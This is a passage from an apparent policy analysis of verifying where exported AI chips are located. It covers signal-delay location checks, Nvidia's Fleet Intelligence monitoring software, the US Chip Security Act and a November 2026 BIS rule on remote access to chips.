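The check is therefore much easier for Singapore than for Seoul or Dubai. A chip that is actually in Singapore can take 15 milliseconds to respond, and the check can still rule out Shenzhen. In Dubai, taking one millisecond to sign the challenge would use up most of the time available. A chip registered in Singapore would still fail the check if it were in Iran, but a careful Iranian buyer could order through Dubai, as the buyers of Super Micro's equipment did two decades ago.

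### Why a slow reply proves little

The owner can delay a reply but can't send one before the challenge arrives. If a chip in Shenzhen waits an extra 14 milliseconds before answering a challenge from Singapore, the round trip takes at least 40 milliseconds and the maximum distance grows to 4,000 km. The delay only makes the chip look farther away, so it can't help the chip pass a 5-millisecond limit.

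A chip that is where its owner says it is can also reply slowly, because internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km, though the cities are 7,500 km apart. It also reports an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which is roughly nine times as far away. By the formula, 356 milliseconds allows a distance of 35,600 km. No two places on Earth are much more than 20,000 km apart, so a reply that slow would not rule out any location.

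A verifier therefore needs a time limit, and has to treat the location of a chip that misses it as unproven rather than assume the chip was smuggled. If the limit is too strict, honest owners face constant inquiries. IAPS ran some experiments with real network delays and thought that chips whose owners had reported their location truthfully might fail the strictest limit, based on the speed of light in a vacuum, more than half the time. Mulligan (2025), in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, points out that deliberate delay can make the area of possible locations suspiciously large, which may itself give regulators a reason to investigate.

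Some designs estimate where the chip probably is, not just how far away it could be. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* proposes that landmarks start by timing messages to one another to learn how delay relates to distance in their region. Several landmarks then measure the delay to the chip, perhaps 20 times each, and each keep their shortest result. The chip is probably in the area where their distance estimates overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists converting delay into distance as a separate technical problem and treats network methods as a supplement to other evidence.

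These estimates are more useful than a maximum distance, but they are easier to manipulate. Suppose that ordinary traffic in a region covers only 100 km per millisecond because of detours and congestion. A chip 400 km away with a direct private line can reply in 4 milliseconds, so an estimate based on ordinary traffic will place it 200 km away. The physical maximum, 400 km, is still correct. The owner can also shift an estimate by delaying replies to some landmarks more than others. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which such attacks moved the apparent location by up to 1,000 km with a 74 percent chance of escaping detection. The maximum is safer for export officials, who mostly need to know that a chip isn't in a forbidden country.

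### Tests so far

Engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports that the demonstration used servers from Google's Cloud Run service as landmarks, so a verifier may not need to build its own network. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, call the prototype rudimentary. Neither account gives the location error in kilometres. The demonstration is good evidence that an H100 can take part in such a check, but it doesn't show how well the check would work against a dishonest owner.

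The best-known accuracy figures come from research on other computers. According to the unsigned design document, Kohls and colleagues (2022) achieved a median error under 100 km in Europe, using 80 landmarks chosen from a network of 3,500 nodes. A 2024 study reached similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks. With a median error of 100 km, half the estimates are off by more than that. Errors of this size hardly matter when distinguishing Singapore from Shenzhen, but they matter a great deal when distinguishing Gdansk from Kaliningrad. Europe and the United States also have dense networks, so the method may be less accurate in the parts of Southeast Asia where smugglers have been most active.

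In June 2026, Alpay and Alpay tested rented AI chips to see whether a customer could check a cloud provider's claims without help from the chip's maker (*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*). To locate one B200, they used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices at known places. Of the 169 devices that responded, they discarded one that reported a physically impossible time, probably because its registered location was wrong. Measurements from the other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of the data centre named by the provider and ruled out all 11 other cities tested as decoys. The nearest device received its answer in 0.79 milliseconds, which means the machine was within 79 km of that device.

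Precision depends heavily on having a landmark nearby, as a second machine, with an older V100, shows. Measurements from the nearest usable device placed the machine within 298 km of that device, and the combined measurements agreed with the provider's claimed location only to within 270 km. In another test, the rented machine timed its own messages to 30 distant points. The tightest limit on its distance from any of them was 3,168 km, and the test could not rule out that the machine, supposedly in Sofia, was in Reykjavik.

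These results are encouraging for honest owners, but the decoys were only places on a map, and nobody moved a chip or tried to cheat. The 44 km figure measures agreement with the location the provider claimed, which nobody seems to have confirmed by a visit. The devices also timed the machine's network connection, not a signed reply from the chip. Alpay and Alpay separately recorded a "fingerprint" of the chip, a map of tiny differences in how long its parts take to reach memory, and put both results in one certificate. The certificate shows that nobody altered the results later, but it is weaker evidence that the chip and the network connection were in the same building.

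### What Fleet Intelligence tells Nvidia

Nvidia has built a monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence, that can contribute to a location check. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an optional program that customers install themselves to watch for faults, overheating and wasted power. The program can read information from a machine but can't change its settings. Nvidia also said its chips had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

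The program sends data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists the chip's serial number and unique identifier, the machine's name, its public and private internet addresses and the hardware addresses of its network cards. The program also reports chip and memory speeds, temperatures, memory use and errors. It doesn't collect the customer's models or documents, but its readings would give Nvidia some idea of how hard the chips are working.

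The items that describe the machine do not include its coordinates. The public internet address is a poor clue to the country, because an owner can route traffic through another country. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports an Nvidia official's explanation that the software can estimate location from delays to servers that Nvidia runs, but it quotes no error figure. That would be the method described above, with Nvidia's servers as the landmarks.

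How far a location check can be trusted depends heavily on the chip's age. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, a Vietnamese report based on The Register, says that every Nvidia data-centre chip has a certificate and that the hardware signs the data it sends, including network delay. Nvidia's own launch post makes a narrower claim. Fleet Intelligence works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but the signed checks work only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin, and the post describes them as checks that nobody has tampered with the chip's firmware and configuration. For a Hopper chip such as the H100 or H200, the service therefore seems to rely on what software on the owner's machine reports. That may be good enough for an honest company's inventory, but it is weak evidence of location if a smuggler controls the machine.

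Customers can see their own chips on a dashboard and download reports, but it is less clear when Nvidia's staff look at the same records. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* says that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer that uses the software. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that the service helps customers produce evidence for audits by BIS and for Nvidia's own visits, rather than automatically sending Nvidia data to catch smugglers with. The data still goes to a service that Nvidia manages, but if Nvidia looks at it only when a customer asks for a report, a customer with something to hide could avoid scrutiny by not asking.

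The service has become less voluntary since its launch. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that new cloud partners in Southeast Asia had to enrol to gain Nvidia's official endorsement and preferred access to its chips. On 30 November, Nvidia extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia also promised physical inspections after delivery, but did not say what would happen to a company that refused.

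Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 chips at that point, probably fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported. The new rule should raise the number quickly, but it applies to cloud companies and doesn't seem to cover an engineering firm or a university that buys one server for its own use.

### Satellites, hidden trackers and inspectors

Satellite positioning is far more precise than signal delay. GPS can locate a receiver to within about three metres in good conditions, while IAPS puts the precision of delay methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km. But satellite signals are faint and often don't reach inside a data centre. Civilian GPS signals are also unencrypted, and researchers have built equipment for about $200 that makes a receiver report a false position. Another team used fake signals to steer a yacht off course without its instruments detecting the change. Europe's Galileo satellites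 now offer signals that a receiver can authenticate, which could help near borders if the owner agreed to install an antenna. A chip would also need a receiver, whereas the delay method can probably use the chip's existing hardware.

Neither method helps much while a server is switched off in a crate, but a tracker hidden in the shipment still works because it has its own battery and transmitter. Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly put trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought were likely to end up in China. A tracker can lead investigators to a warehouse that appears on no invoice. But it follows the box or the server case, not the chip, and smugglers who repack the goods may find it or throw it away. Its battery also runs out. Trackers are therefore best for following shipments that officials already suspect. Officials would have little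 reason to hide one in an unremarkable order for a single server.

An inspector on site can examine the machines and ask questions, but visits are expensive. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using signal delay for continuous checks and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. Video calls could serve as an intermediate check. An auditor might ask staff to walk to a particular rack and hold up a code, making it harder to substitute a recording or an AI-generated video. Signal delay would have been useful in the alleged Super Micro scheme, because the thousands of dummy servers could not have signed a challenge.

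### What silence from a chip proves

A chip can respond only when it has power and a network connection, so the method can't locate chips during shipping or storage. Megaspeed's boxed chips could not have replied even if all of them were in Malaysia. The owner's firewall must also let the check through, and firewalls normally block messages from unknown servers. Some honest owners, such as banks or hospitals, may not want machines that handle sensitive data to respond to outsiders at all.

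When a landmark receives no valid answer from a chip, the chip may be in China, in a crate, behind a misconfigured firewall or broken. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year because of faults. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would lose about 450 a year to faults, and one smuggled server would add eight chips to that total.

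Which chips stop responding, and when, is more informative than how many do. Faulty chips fail at scattered times and places, so if 500 chips from one shipment never respond, or all stop on the same weekend, that suggests diversion and gives an investigator good reason to call the owner. The unsigned *Location Verification for AI Chips* recommends flagging a chip only after suspicious readings over several hours or days, and requiring owners to report when they sell or retire one. The verifier also needs a record of who owns each chip to know whom to call.

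Owners who don't respond to a location check face consequences only if they are required to respond, and Congress has been debating whether to require it. Some proposals would also make a chip slow down or stop when its location can't be verified, but critics fear that this feature would let a government or a hacker shut down honest customers' machines.

A stolen key can make a chip appear to be somewhere it isn't, which is worse than the chip not answering at all. Someone who extracted the key could put it on a small computer in Singapore, which would sign every challenge while the real chip ran elsewhere. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) warns that a person with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key, and proposes identifying chips by differences in their hardware instead. Alpay and Alpay's work gives this idea some support. Their fingerprint told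 two chips apart with 100 percent accuracy, but the chips were different models. A smuggler would more likely need to pass off one B200 as another, which would be harder to detect.

James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from AI, told Mulligan that the key is tiny, sits on the die and is difficult to remove. Removing it would take highly specialised tools, and because each chip has its own key, stealing one doesn't reveal the others. A government laboratory might manage it for a few valuable machines, but a trader with 2,000 eight-chip servers would have to repeat the work 16,000 times. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, Maarten Bron of the test-equipment company Keysight warns that secrets recovered from discarded hardware could give another machine a false identity.

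The landmarks also have to be trustworthy. If a chip measures its own distance from public servers, an owner with a private data centre can set up fake servers nearby. Scott Best of Rambus, a chip-security company, says authenticating the servers solves this problem. Hackers might also take over real landmarks. IAPS cites research in which an attacker who controlled a third of them could shift the estimated location by about 700 km. Placing landmarks close to a border improves precision, but landmarks inside a hostile country are easier for its government to attack.

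Chips already in use would need new software. In December 2025, Nvidia was considering extending the software to its older Hopper and Ampere generations, and Hopper chips can now join Fleet Intelligence, though without the signed checks. Honest owners might install an update if Nvidia made it a condition of support, but whoever received the H100s that went from India to Russia has no reason to install it. An update could at most narrow the search for chips that have already disappeared, by accounting for those that honest owners still have.

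### What a landmark network would cost

The equipment is cheap compared with the chips. Transformer reports IAPS's estimate of 100 to 500 landmarks, each costing about $25,000 a year, for a total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Avellar and Grunewald use the same range and add less than $1 million for developing the chip software. Even the highest figure comes to about $2 per chip when spread over six million chips, roughly a year of Nvidia's expected sales.

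The summary of IAPS's 2024 study gave a more optimistic estimate, with a total cost below $1 million for several years. At $25,000 a year per landmark, that would pay for about ten landmarks over four years. Ten might be enough for a trial around Singapore and Malaysia but not for a worldwide network. IAPS thought several landmarks each would probably be enough for Africa, Australia, the Americas and Western Europe, because they are far from the restricted countries. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, each large city or subregion would need its own landmark.

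None of these estimates seems to include staff to investigate failed checks. If 1 percent of six million chips failed the check in a year, and each failure took an average of one hour to resolve, the work would occupy about 30 people full time. Nvidia could afford that, but BIS had only six export control officers for most of Asia in 2024. Visiting suspicious sites or changing customers' networks would cost more. The cost would fall considerably if one phone call could explain why all the chips in a data centre had stopped responding.

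### A single server in a private room

Signal-delay checks have an advantage over inspections when the buyer is small. They test each chip separately, so including a customer with eight chips costs almost nothing extra. If somebody bought a server in Malaysia, enrolled it and then connected it to the internet in Iran, the next check would probably reveal the move as easily as it would for a cluster of thousands of chips.

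But a small group has little reason to connect its chips to a network, whereas a cloud company must do so to serve customers elsewhere. Someone who wants to run or fine-tune an open-weight model can copy it onto a disk, carry the disk to the chips and never connect them. Best describes a similar case, in which somebody flies a system from Canada to North Korea for use in a private data centre. A landmark would receive no answer from that system, but eight chips that don't respond could easily be in a server that is broken or in storage.

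The method doesn't help if the group uses the chips in a permitted country. If a criminal gang bought a server through a front company in Singapore and ran it there, its chips would pass every location check.

If a server does leave, its last signed reply may be the most useful evidence. Suppose its eight chips replied from Kuala Lumpur every day until 3 March and then all stopped. An investigator would know roughly when the server went offline and could ask whoever owned it that day to produce a bill of sale or show the machine. The owner may have a good explanation. If the server is already in North Korea, the inquiry would be too late to recover it, but might still lead to the middleman before he sells another.

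## The Chip Security Act

A location check achieves little if a chip's owner can ignore it. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make the Commerce Department require evidence that AI chips sold abroad have not gone to embargoed countries. On 3 December 2026, the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

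### What the bill requires

Bill Huizenga, a Republican representative from Michigan, offered a full version of the act on 28 June 2026 as an amendment to the House defence bill (U.S. House, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). Lawmakers circulated revised versions in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), so the final wording may differ.

Huizenga's text covers AI chips and servers that are already on the export control list and that companies design or market for data centres. It leaves out gaming cards, ordinary central processors and chips that mainly route network traffic. The requirement applies when someone exports a covered chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another or transfers it within a foreign country. Chips inside the United States are exempt.

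Commerce could accept signal checks from a trusted landmark server, periodic on-site audits or inventories, or periodic statements that every chip is accounted for. It could also accept any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern". A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, such as North Korea, Iran, Russia or China, or any other country that Commerce adds. The methods can vary by region and by buyer.

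The written statements suit an American cloud company that runs its own data centres abroad. To use them, the company must certify that it keeps secure and continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The text also allows statements from any other organisation that Commerce considers reliable, but the condition about continuous control mentions only American companies and their subsidiaries. Commerce could impose the same condition on everyone else, and would need to, because Nvidia was still vouching for Megaspeed five months after it stopped selling to the company.

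Commerce would have to report to Congress on possible methods within 210 days, propose rules within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. If the president signs the bill in late December 2026, those deadlines would fall in July, September and December 2027. The rule could require only techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law, and only as far as they fit Commerce's own recommendations, so the department would largely decide how strict the system would be.

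Commerce may also require companies to tell BIS when a check cannot confirm that a chip has not been diverted, including when there is evidence of tampering. Companies first get a reasonable time to make repairs. Within two years, and then annually for three more, Commerce must study better methods and estimate the cost of defeating them on a large scale. It can then choose whether to require those methods.

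Commerce may also keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, and may require anyone in the supply chain, from designer to distributor, to provide the information for it. It may waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they place an undue burden on American competitiveness, but it must first give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

### How the text changed

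Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. Huizenga and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a House bill a week later. The U.S. House's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft rewrite dated 15 July 2025, listed acceptable methods for the first time and gave Commerce more time.

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House draft, July 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
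|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What a check must establish | The chip's location | The chip's location | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern |
| Methods named | None | Signal checks, audits, certification by US-headquartered companies | The same, plus statements from others that Commerce considers reliable |
| Reports of suspected diversion | Licence holders must make them | Licence holders must make them | Commerce may require them |
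| Better methods found later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Remote shut-off | Commerce must study ways to alter illicitly acquired chips | The bill does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch | The bill does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own substitute by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) describes a similar choice between audits, legal attestations and location trackers. Chipmakers would have to share credible information about diversion, according to a summary from the House committee on China cited in Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. If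 the summary is accurate, reporting was still mandatory in March and became optional by June.

The change in what companies must report matters more for small buyers than the longer deadline does. The 2025 Senate bill would have required a licence holder to report learning that a chip was somewhere other than the place named in the licence, or with a different user. The June 2026 text mentions only diversion to a destination of concern. A licence holder who learned that a company in Singapore had sold its server to a local criminal gang would have had to report it under the 2025 bill, but not under the June 2026 text.

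The newer text is stronger on reporting. The 2025 duty to report began only when a company obtained credible information that something was wrong, so a company could avoid the duty by not looking for any. The 2026 version lets Commerce demand a report whenever a check fails to account for a chip, even if the only sign of a problem is that the chip didn't respond.

### The defence bill

Huizenga had already tried in August 2025 to attach a version of the Act to that year's defence bill through an amendment (U.S. House, 2025). The 2026 attempt had much broader support. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported in July that the Senate's version of the defence bill would include the Act and two other chip bills. American Compass, a conservative policy group, joined Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation in asking House leaders to keep all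 three. After the Megaspeed affair became public, both the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, spoke in favour of including chip restrictions in the final package. In November the Trump administration was discussing the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them, according to *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026).

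Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave his approval on 3 December, shortly before Jensen Huang testified to his committee. The journalist Maggie Eastland reports that Scott was the last lawmaker who had to agree, and that the bills had undergone "minimal changes", according to people familiar with the private talks, who expected the package to be released within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for the last half century, so the Act will probably become law, but as of 4 December neither chamber had voted on the final package.

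### Fears of a hidden switch

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip had a "backdoor", a hidden way for outsiders to get in. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips, and American experts' claims that Nvidia had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and nobody has publicly produced evidence that the H20 had one.

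Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote a few days later that chips should not have kill switches or backdoors. He argued that a phone's owner can choose to turn on a feature that finds or wipes the phone, but the owner of a chip with a built-in switch would have no such choice. He also cited the Clipper chip of the 1990s, an American encryption device that gave the government a way to read users' messages and that researchers found to have serious flaws.

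Suspicion of the bill had some basis in its original wording. The 2025 Senate bill required Commerce to examine ways to "modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, which could include disabling them, and to impose any additional mechanism it found appropriate. In response, the House draft of July 2025 stated that nothing in the bill directs Commerce to require kill switches, geofencing (which stops a chip from working outside a permitted area), or hardware-based location checks. The June 2026 text keeps this language, but the part about location checks now covers only those that need physical changes to the hardware.

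This wording is weaker than a ban. The bill does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, but it may still allow Commerce to do so, and the same list of safeguards preserves the department's other powers under export law. Officials who used the Act to require a kill switch would be going against Congress's evident intent and would probably be sued. If Congress wants to reassure foreign buyers, it could forbid Commerce from requiring one.

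Foster's plans make the reassurance less convincing. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, reports that he intends to propose a stricter bill in 2027. It would require advanced chips to have a licence to operate and to verify that licence before connecting. A government that could refuse or cancel the licence could stop the chip from being used as intended. His proposal is not part of the Chip Security Act, but a foreign customer who buys chips to use for five years will reasonably ask what the next law might add.

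Replying to a signal check does not by itself give anyone control over a chip. The reply identifies the chip and shows roughly how far it is from the landmark, which does not need to send the chip any other instruction. The software that answers the check could still contain a flaw, so the method needs outside testing before millions of machines run it.

### Privacy and security

China's regulator also presented its inquiry as a defence of Chinese users' data. Chip owners elsewhere have a similar interest in privacy, even though a location check does not read their files. A list of who has which chips, and where, would show competitors how much computing power a company was building up, and would show foreign governments where a country's ministries kept their chips. Huizenga's text directs Commerce to work out how the rules can apply in countries with data privacy laws or laws that keep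 data within their borders, but it sets no limits on how long Commerce may keep the records or which other agencies may see them.

Reber's main concern was that hackers would find and use any built-in means of control. Most of that argument applies to a kill switch, not a signal check, but the record of chip locations would also be worth stealing. The July 2025 draft did not direct Commerce to require anything that would "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity. By June 2026 the wording was "meaningfully undermine", which suggests that the drafters expected and accepted a small added risk.

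Companies that sell chip-security or testing products, including Rambus and Keysight, could gain business from a new legal requirement. Scott Best of Rambus and Maarten Bron of Keysight have commented on how to protect location checks, and both may well be right despite their companies' interest. The Act could reduce Nvidia's sales, but it could also make Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence the usual way to comply.

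### Cost, feasibility and trust in American chips

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements new, unproven and possibly unworkable. Foster says that when he asked Nvidia's representatives about this in private, they told him that of course they could do it. This is weak evidence, because they put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia's conduct is better evidence. It had launched Fleet Intelligence three months before the association's statement and had confirmed to Reuters that the software could detect which country a chip was in. In November 2026 it made the software compulsory for some of its overseas customers.

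The Congressional Budget Office expects the March version to require ten more employees at BIS, at an average of $240,000 each a year, for a total of $12 million through 2031. It also expects private companies' costs to stay below a legal threshold of $214 million a year. That estimate covers only the cost of supplying information for companies that do not need a licence. It leaves out what licensed exporters would spend on audits or signal checks, because the office does not count new conditions on an export licence as a legal mandate.

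Those costs depend on the method. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, concluded in September 2026 that signal checks were the cheapest option, Infobae reports. Audits require people and travel, but they cost little compared with the goods being inspected. A $3,000 visit to a customer with one server would add about 1 percent to the price of a $270,000 server. Finding enough competent inspectors would be harder than paying for them.

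Ten employees could probably handle the reports. Suppose a million exported chips were subject to checks, 1 percent failed them in a year, and chips in the same eight-chip server failed together. BIS would receive 1,250 reports that year, or 125 for each employee. But the employees would also have to write the rules and process licences, and none of them would be stationed in a city such as Kuala Lumpur to inspect sites in person.

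Reber argued that built-in controls would damage trust in American technology, and China's reaction gives his argument some support. By mid-August 2025, when the Act was still a proposal, Chinese authorities were reportedly discouraging companies from buying the H20. They also wanted to promote Chinese chips, so the backdoor allegation may have been partly a pretext. Buyers in other countries may object more to the exemption for chips inside the United States, since they would have to accept a check that American owners can avoid.

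Cotton anticipated this objection in his bill, arguing that reliable checks could allow looser controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. Under the June 2026 version, Commerce would be asked to recommend such changes, but none are guaranteed. An honest data centre in Malaysia would have good reason to accept signal checks if they spared it months of waiting for a licence, but little reason otherwise.

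### Which purchases would it reveal?

The Act's sponsors talk mainly about China, but its definition of a destination of concern also covers North Korea, Iran and Russia. The Act would have been most useful against the Indian shipments to Russia in 2024. With monthly signal checks, the first servers would have failed to respond from India within weeks, and Dell could have stopped selling. An annual audit would have come after the last shipment. If the 1,111 servers moved at a steady pace over five months and Dell had stopped supplying them after two, about 670 would never have reached Russia. This estimate also assumes that the exporter had no stockpile before the first check and that Dell acted promptly on the failures.

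The choice of method would matter just as much in a scheme like the one alleged at Super Micro. The bill allows on-site audits, but prosecutors say the dummy servers passed two inspections. The bill also allows methods to be combined, so Commerce could reduce this risk by requiring both signal checks and audits for large customers.

A single server sent from Malaysia to Iran or North Korea would probably show up only as a failure to respond to a signal check. Whether anyone investigated would depend on who had to report that failure. Erich Grunewald told Transformer that shell companies re-export anywhere from a handful to 10,000 smuggled chips and then disappear. A reporting duty that fell only on the current owner would be useless in such cases. The Act lets Commerce decide who must report, and the chip designer or server maker would be a better choice because it will still exist a year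 later. Commerce could undo much of the benefit by letting small customers file an annual declaration instead of undergoing signal checks.

Some purchases would escape the Act altogether:

- A gang that ran its server in a permitted country such as Singapore would still pass every check.
- A smuggler who bought chips in Texas and shipped them out under a false label, as Alan Hao Hsu did, would be buying exempt goods and would never declare the export that triggers the requirement. Nvidia could put the same software on every chip it sells, but the Act would not make anyone in Texas run it.
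- Somebody who rented computing power or stole a cloud account would not move a chip at all. Eastland reports that a companion bill, the AI Overwatch Act, deals with remote access, but its provisions are aimed at Chinese AI companies.
- The graphics card that researchers in North Korea reportedly used would be exempt as a gaming product.

For chips that left the United States before the rule took effect, the requirement would apply the next time someone re-exported them or transferred them within a foreign country. A reseller in Malaysia, for example, would have to arrange a check before selling an old H100 server. If a dishonest reseller skipped the check, the missing response would not stand out to Commerce, because the chip had never responded before. For the first few years, a buyer who wanted one or two servers could therefore avoid the Act by buying used ones.

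## The United States rule of November 2026

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 mainly concerns renting computing power, which the Chip Security Act would not cover. BIS (2026) says the rule, "Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors", is meant to stop companies from evading the chip controls through data centres in third countries. Companies must obey the rule now, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and can still change it.

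BIS has to enforce the rule, but according to the same announcement, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed BIS to issue it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

### Renting more than 757 chips

Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that for nearly twenty years, BIS did not treat the sale of cloud computing power as an export. Chinese companies took advantage of this. For example, the blacklisted company iFlyTek rented Nvidia's A100 chips through cloud providers and third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*.

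Many people doubted that BIS had the legal power to stop such rentals. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026 to give it that power, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), but the bill also needed the Senate's approval. The November rule avoids the problem by regulating the chips in the data centre instead of the rental. A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in Macau or a Group D:5 country, or their subsidiaries, access to more than 12 million TPP. Country Group D:5 is the list of 22 arms-embargoed countries.

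An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit in H100s is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can therefore offer these customers up to 757 H100s without a licence, enough for 94 full servers of eight. The limit is the same for the H200 and is 222 for the faster B300. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives TechCrunch's rounded figure of 750 for the H100.

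It is not entirely clear whether the limit applies to each customer or to all customers combined. National Law Review (2026) describes access given to "a company", while Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) refers to "companies". If each customer has its own limit, a data centre could rent 700 H100s to each of ten Chinese companies. The rule's phrase "aggregate TPP" seems to suggest a combined limit, but it could also mean the total for one customer's chips. BIS could clarify this with one sentence in the final version.

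Several sites count as one if they are networked to share work and operate as a single pool, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings. But a Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected providers and use them for separate projects, as long as it didn't link them. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computers that serve D:5 customers from the rest, which would be a lawful way to keep the total down.

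The limit also doesn't depend on how long the chips are rented. It covers a company that rents 2,000 H100s for a week but not one that rents 757 for a year, although the second gets about 20 times as much computing. On the same assumptions as before, 757 H100s could train a model like DeepSeek-V3.2 twice in a year. A limit in chip-hours, which cloud providers already log, would more closely reflect how much training a customer could do. But a seller can read the number of chips in a contract before delivery, whereas chip-hours are known only afterwards.

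The rule also covers indirect access. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that it applies when a data centre's customer is a company from an unrestricted country that trains AI models for a D:5 company. The rule also applies if the use of the chips changes later. If a Thai data centre buys chips to serve local banks and then rents 1,000 of them to a company from Shenzhen, the data centre needs American permission for the change, even if it took no part in the original export. The seller must tell the data centre about this requirement at the time of sale.

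Data centres that already provided this much computing to D:5 companies must obtain a licence by about 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, or face restrictions on future exports. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) points out that the deadline applies to data centres providing a "significant volume" of computing, a term the rule doesn't define, though 12 million TPP is a reasonable guess. These restrictions would hurt a cloud company that needs new chips every year but would have little effect on one that has already bought all the chips it wants.

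The rule exempts one kind of computing, commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that people see online. A data centre may serve D:5 companies without a licence if they use the chips only for these systems and the exporter files a report with BIS. Systems that generate text, images or software don't qualify. The same chips can run both kinds of system, so the exemption depends on somebody checking what the customer runs.

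In the rule's introduction, BIS also claims that an earlier control on chips "for" companies headquartered in D:5 countries always covered data centres where such a company was the remote user of more than half the computing. Holland & Knight reports that BIS wants companies that broke this requirement to disclose it voluntarily. If BIS is right, some rentals to Chinese companies that looked lawful before November, perhaps including some of Megaspeed's, needed a licence all along. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past projects "contestable". A company that relied on years of official advice that renting was outside the rules would have a fair defence.

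### Asking who owns the customer

An exporter must obtain evidence about a data centre's customer checks, and that evidence must cover whether anyone in Macau or a D:5 country directly or indirectly owns or controls the customers. The law firms disagree about what happens if the data centre refuses to provide it. National Law Review and A&O Shearman call a refusal a red flag that the exporter must resolve, which it might do with evidence from elsewhere, such as a company register. Holland & Knight says that BIS will presume the exporter knew of the forbidden use, which would make it much harder for the sale to go ahead.

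In either case the exporter relies on someone else's inquiry. The data centre asks the customer who its owners are, and the exporter asks the data centre what it found. A customer that hides its owner behind a shell company can deceive both. The checks should work better against large companies. A Chinese technology group that wants thousands of chips has employees, a reputation and audited accounts, so it would have difficulty passing as a Singapore start-up.

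### Licences for five countries and the Emirates

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, because the US government thinks the risk of diversion there is unusually high. BIS will decide case by case, considering how well the country enforces export controls and cooperates with American investigators. Commerce can add more countries, and it has threatened to respond to countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and Entity List designations.

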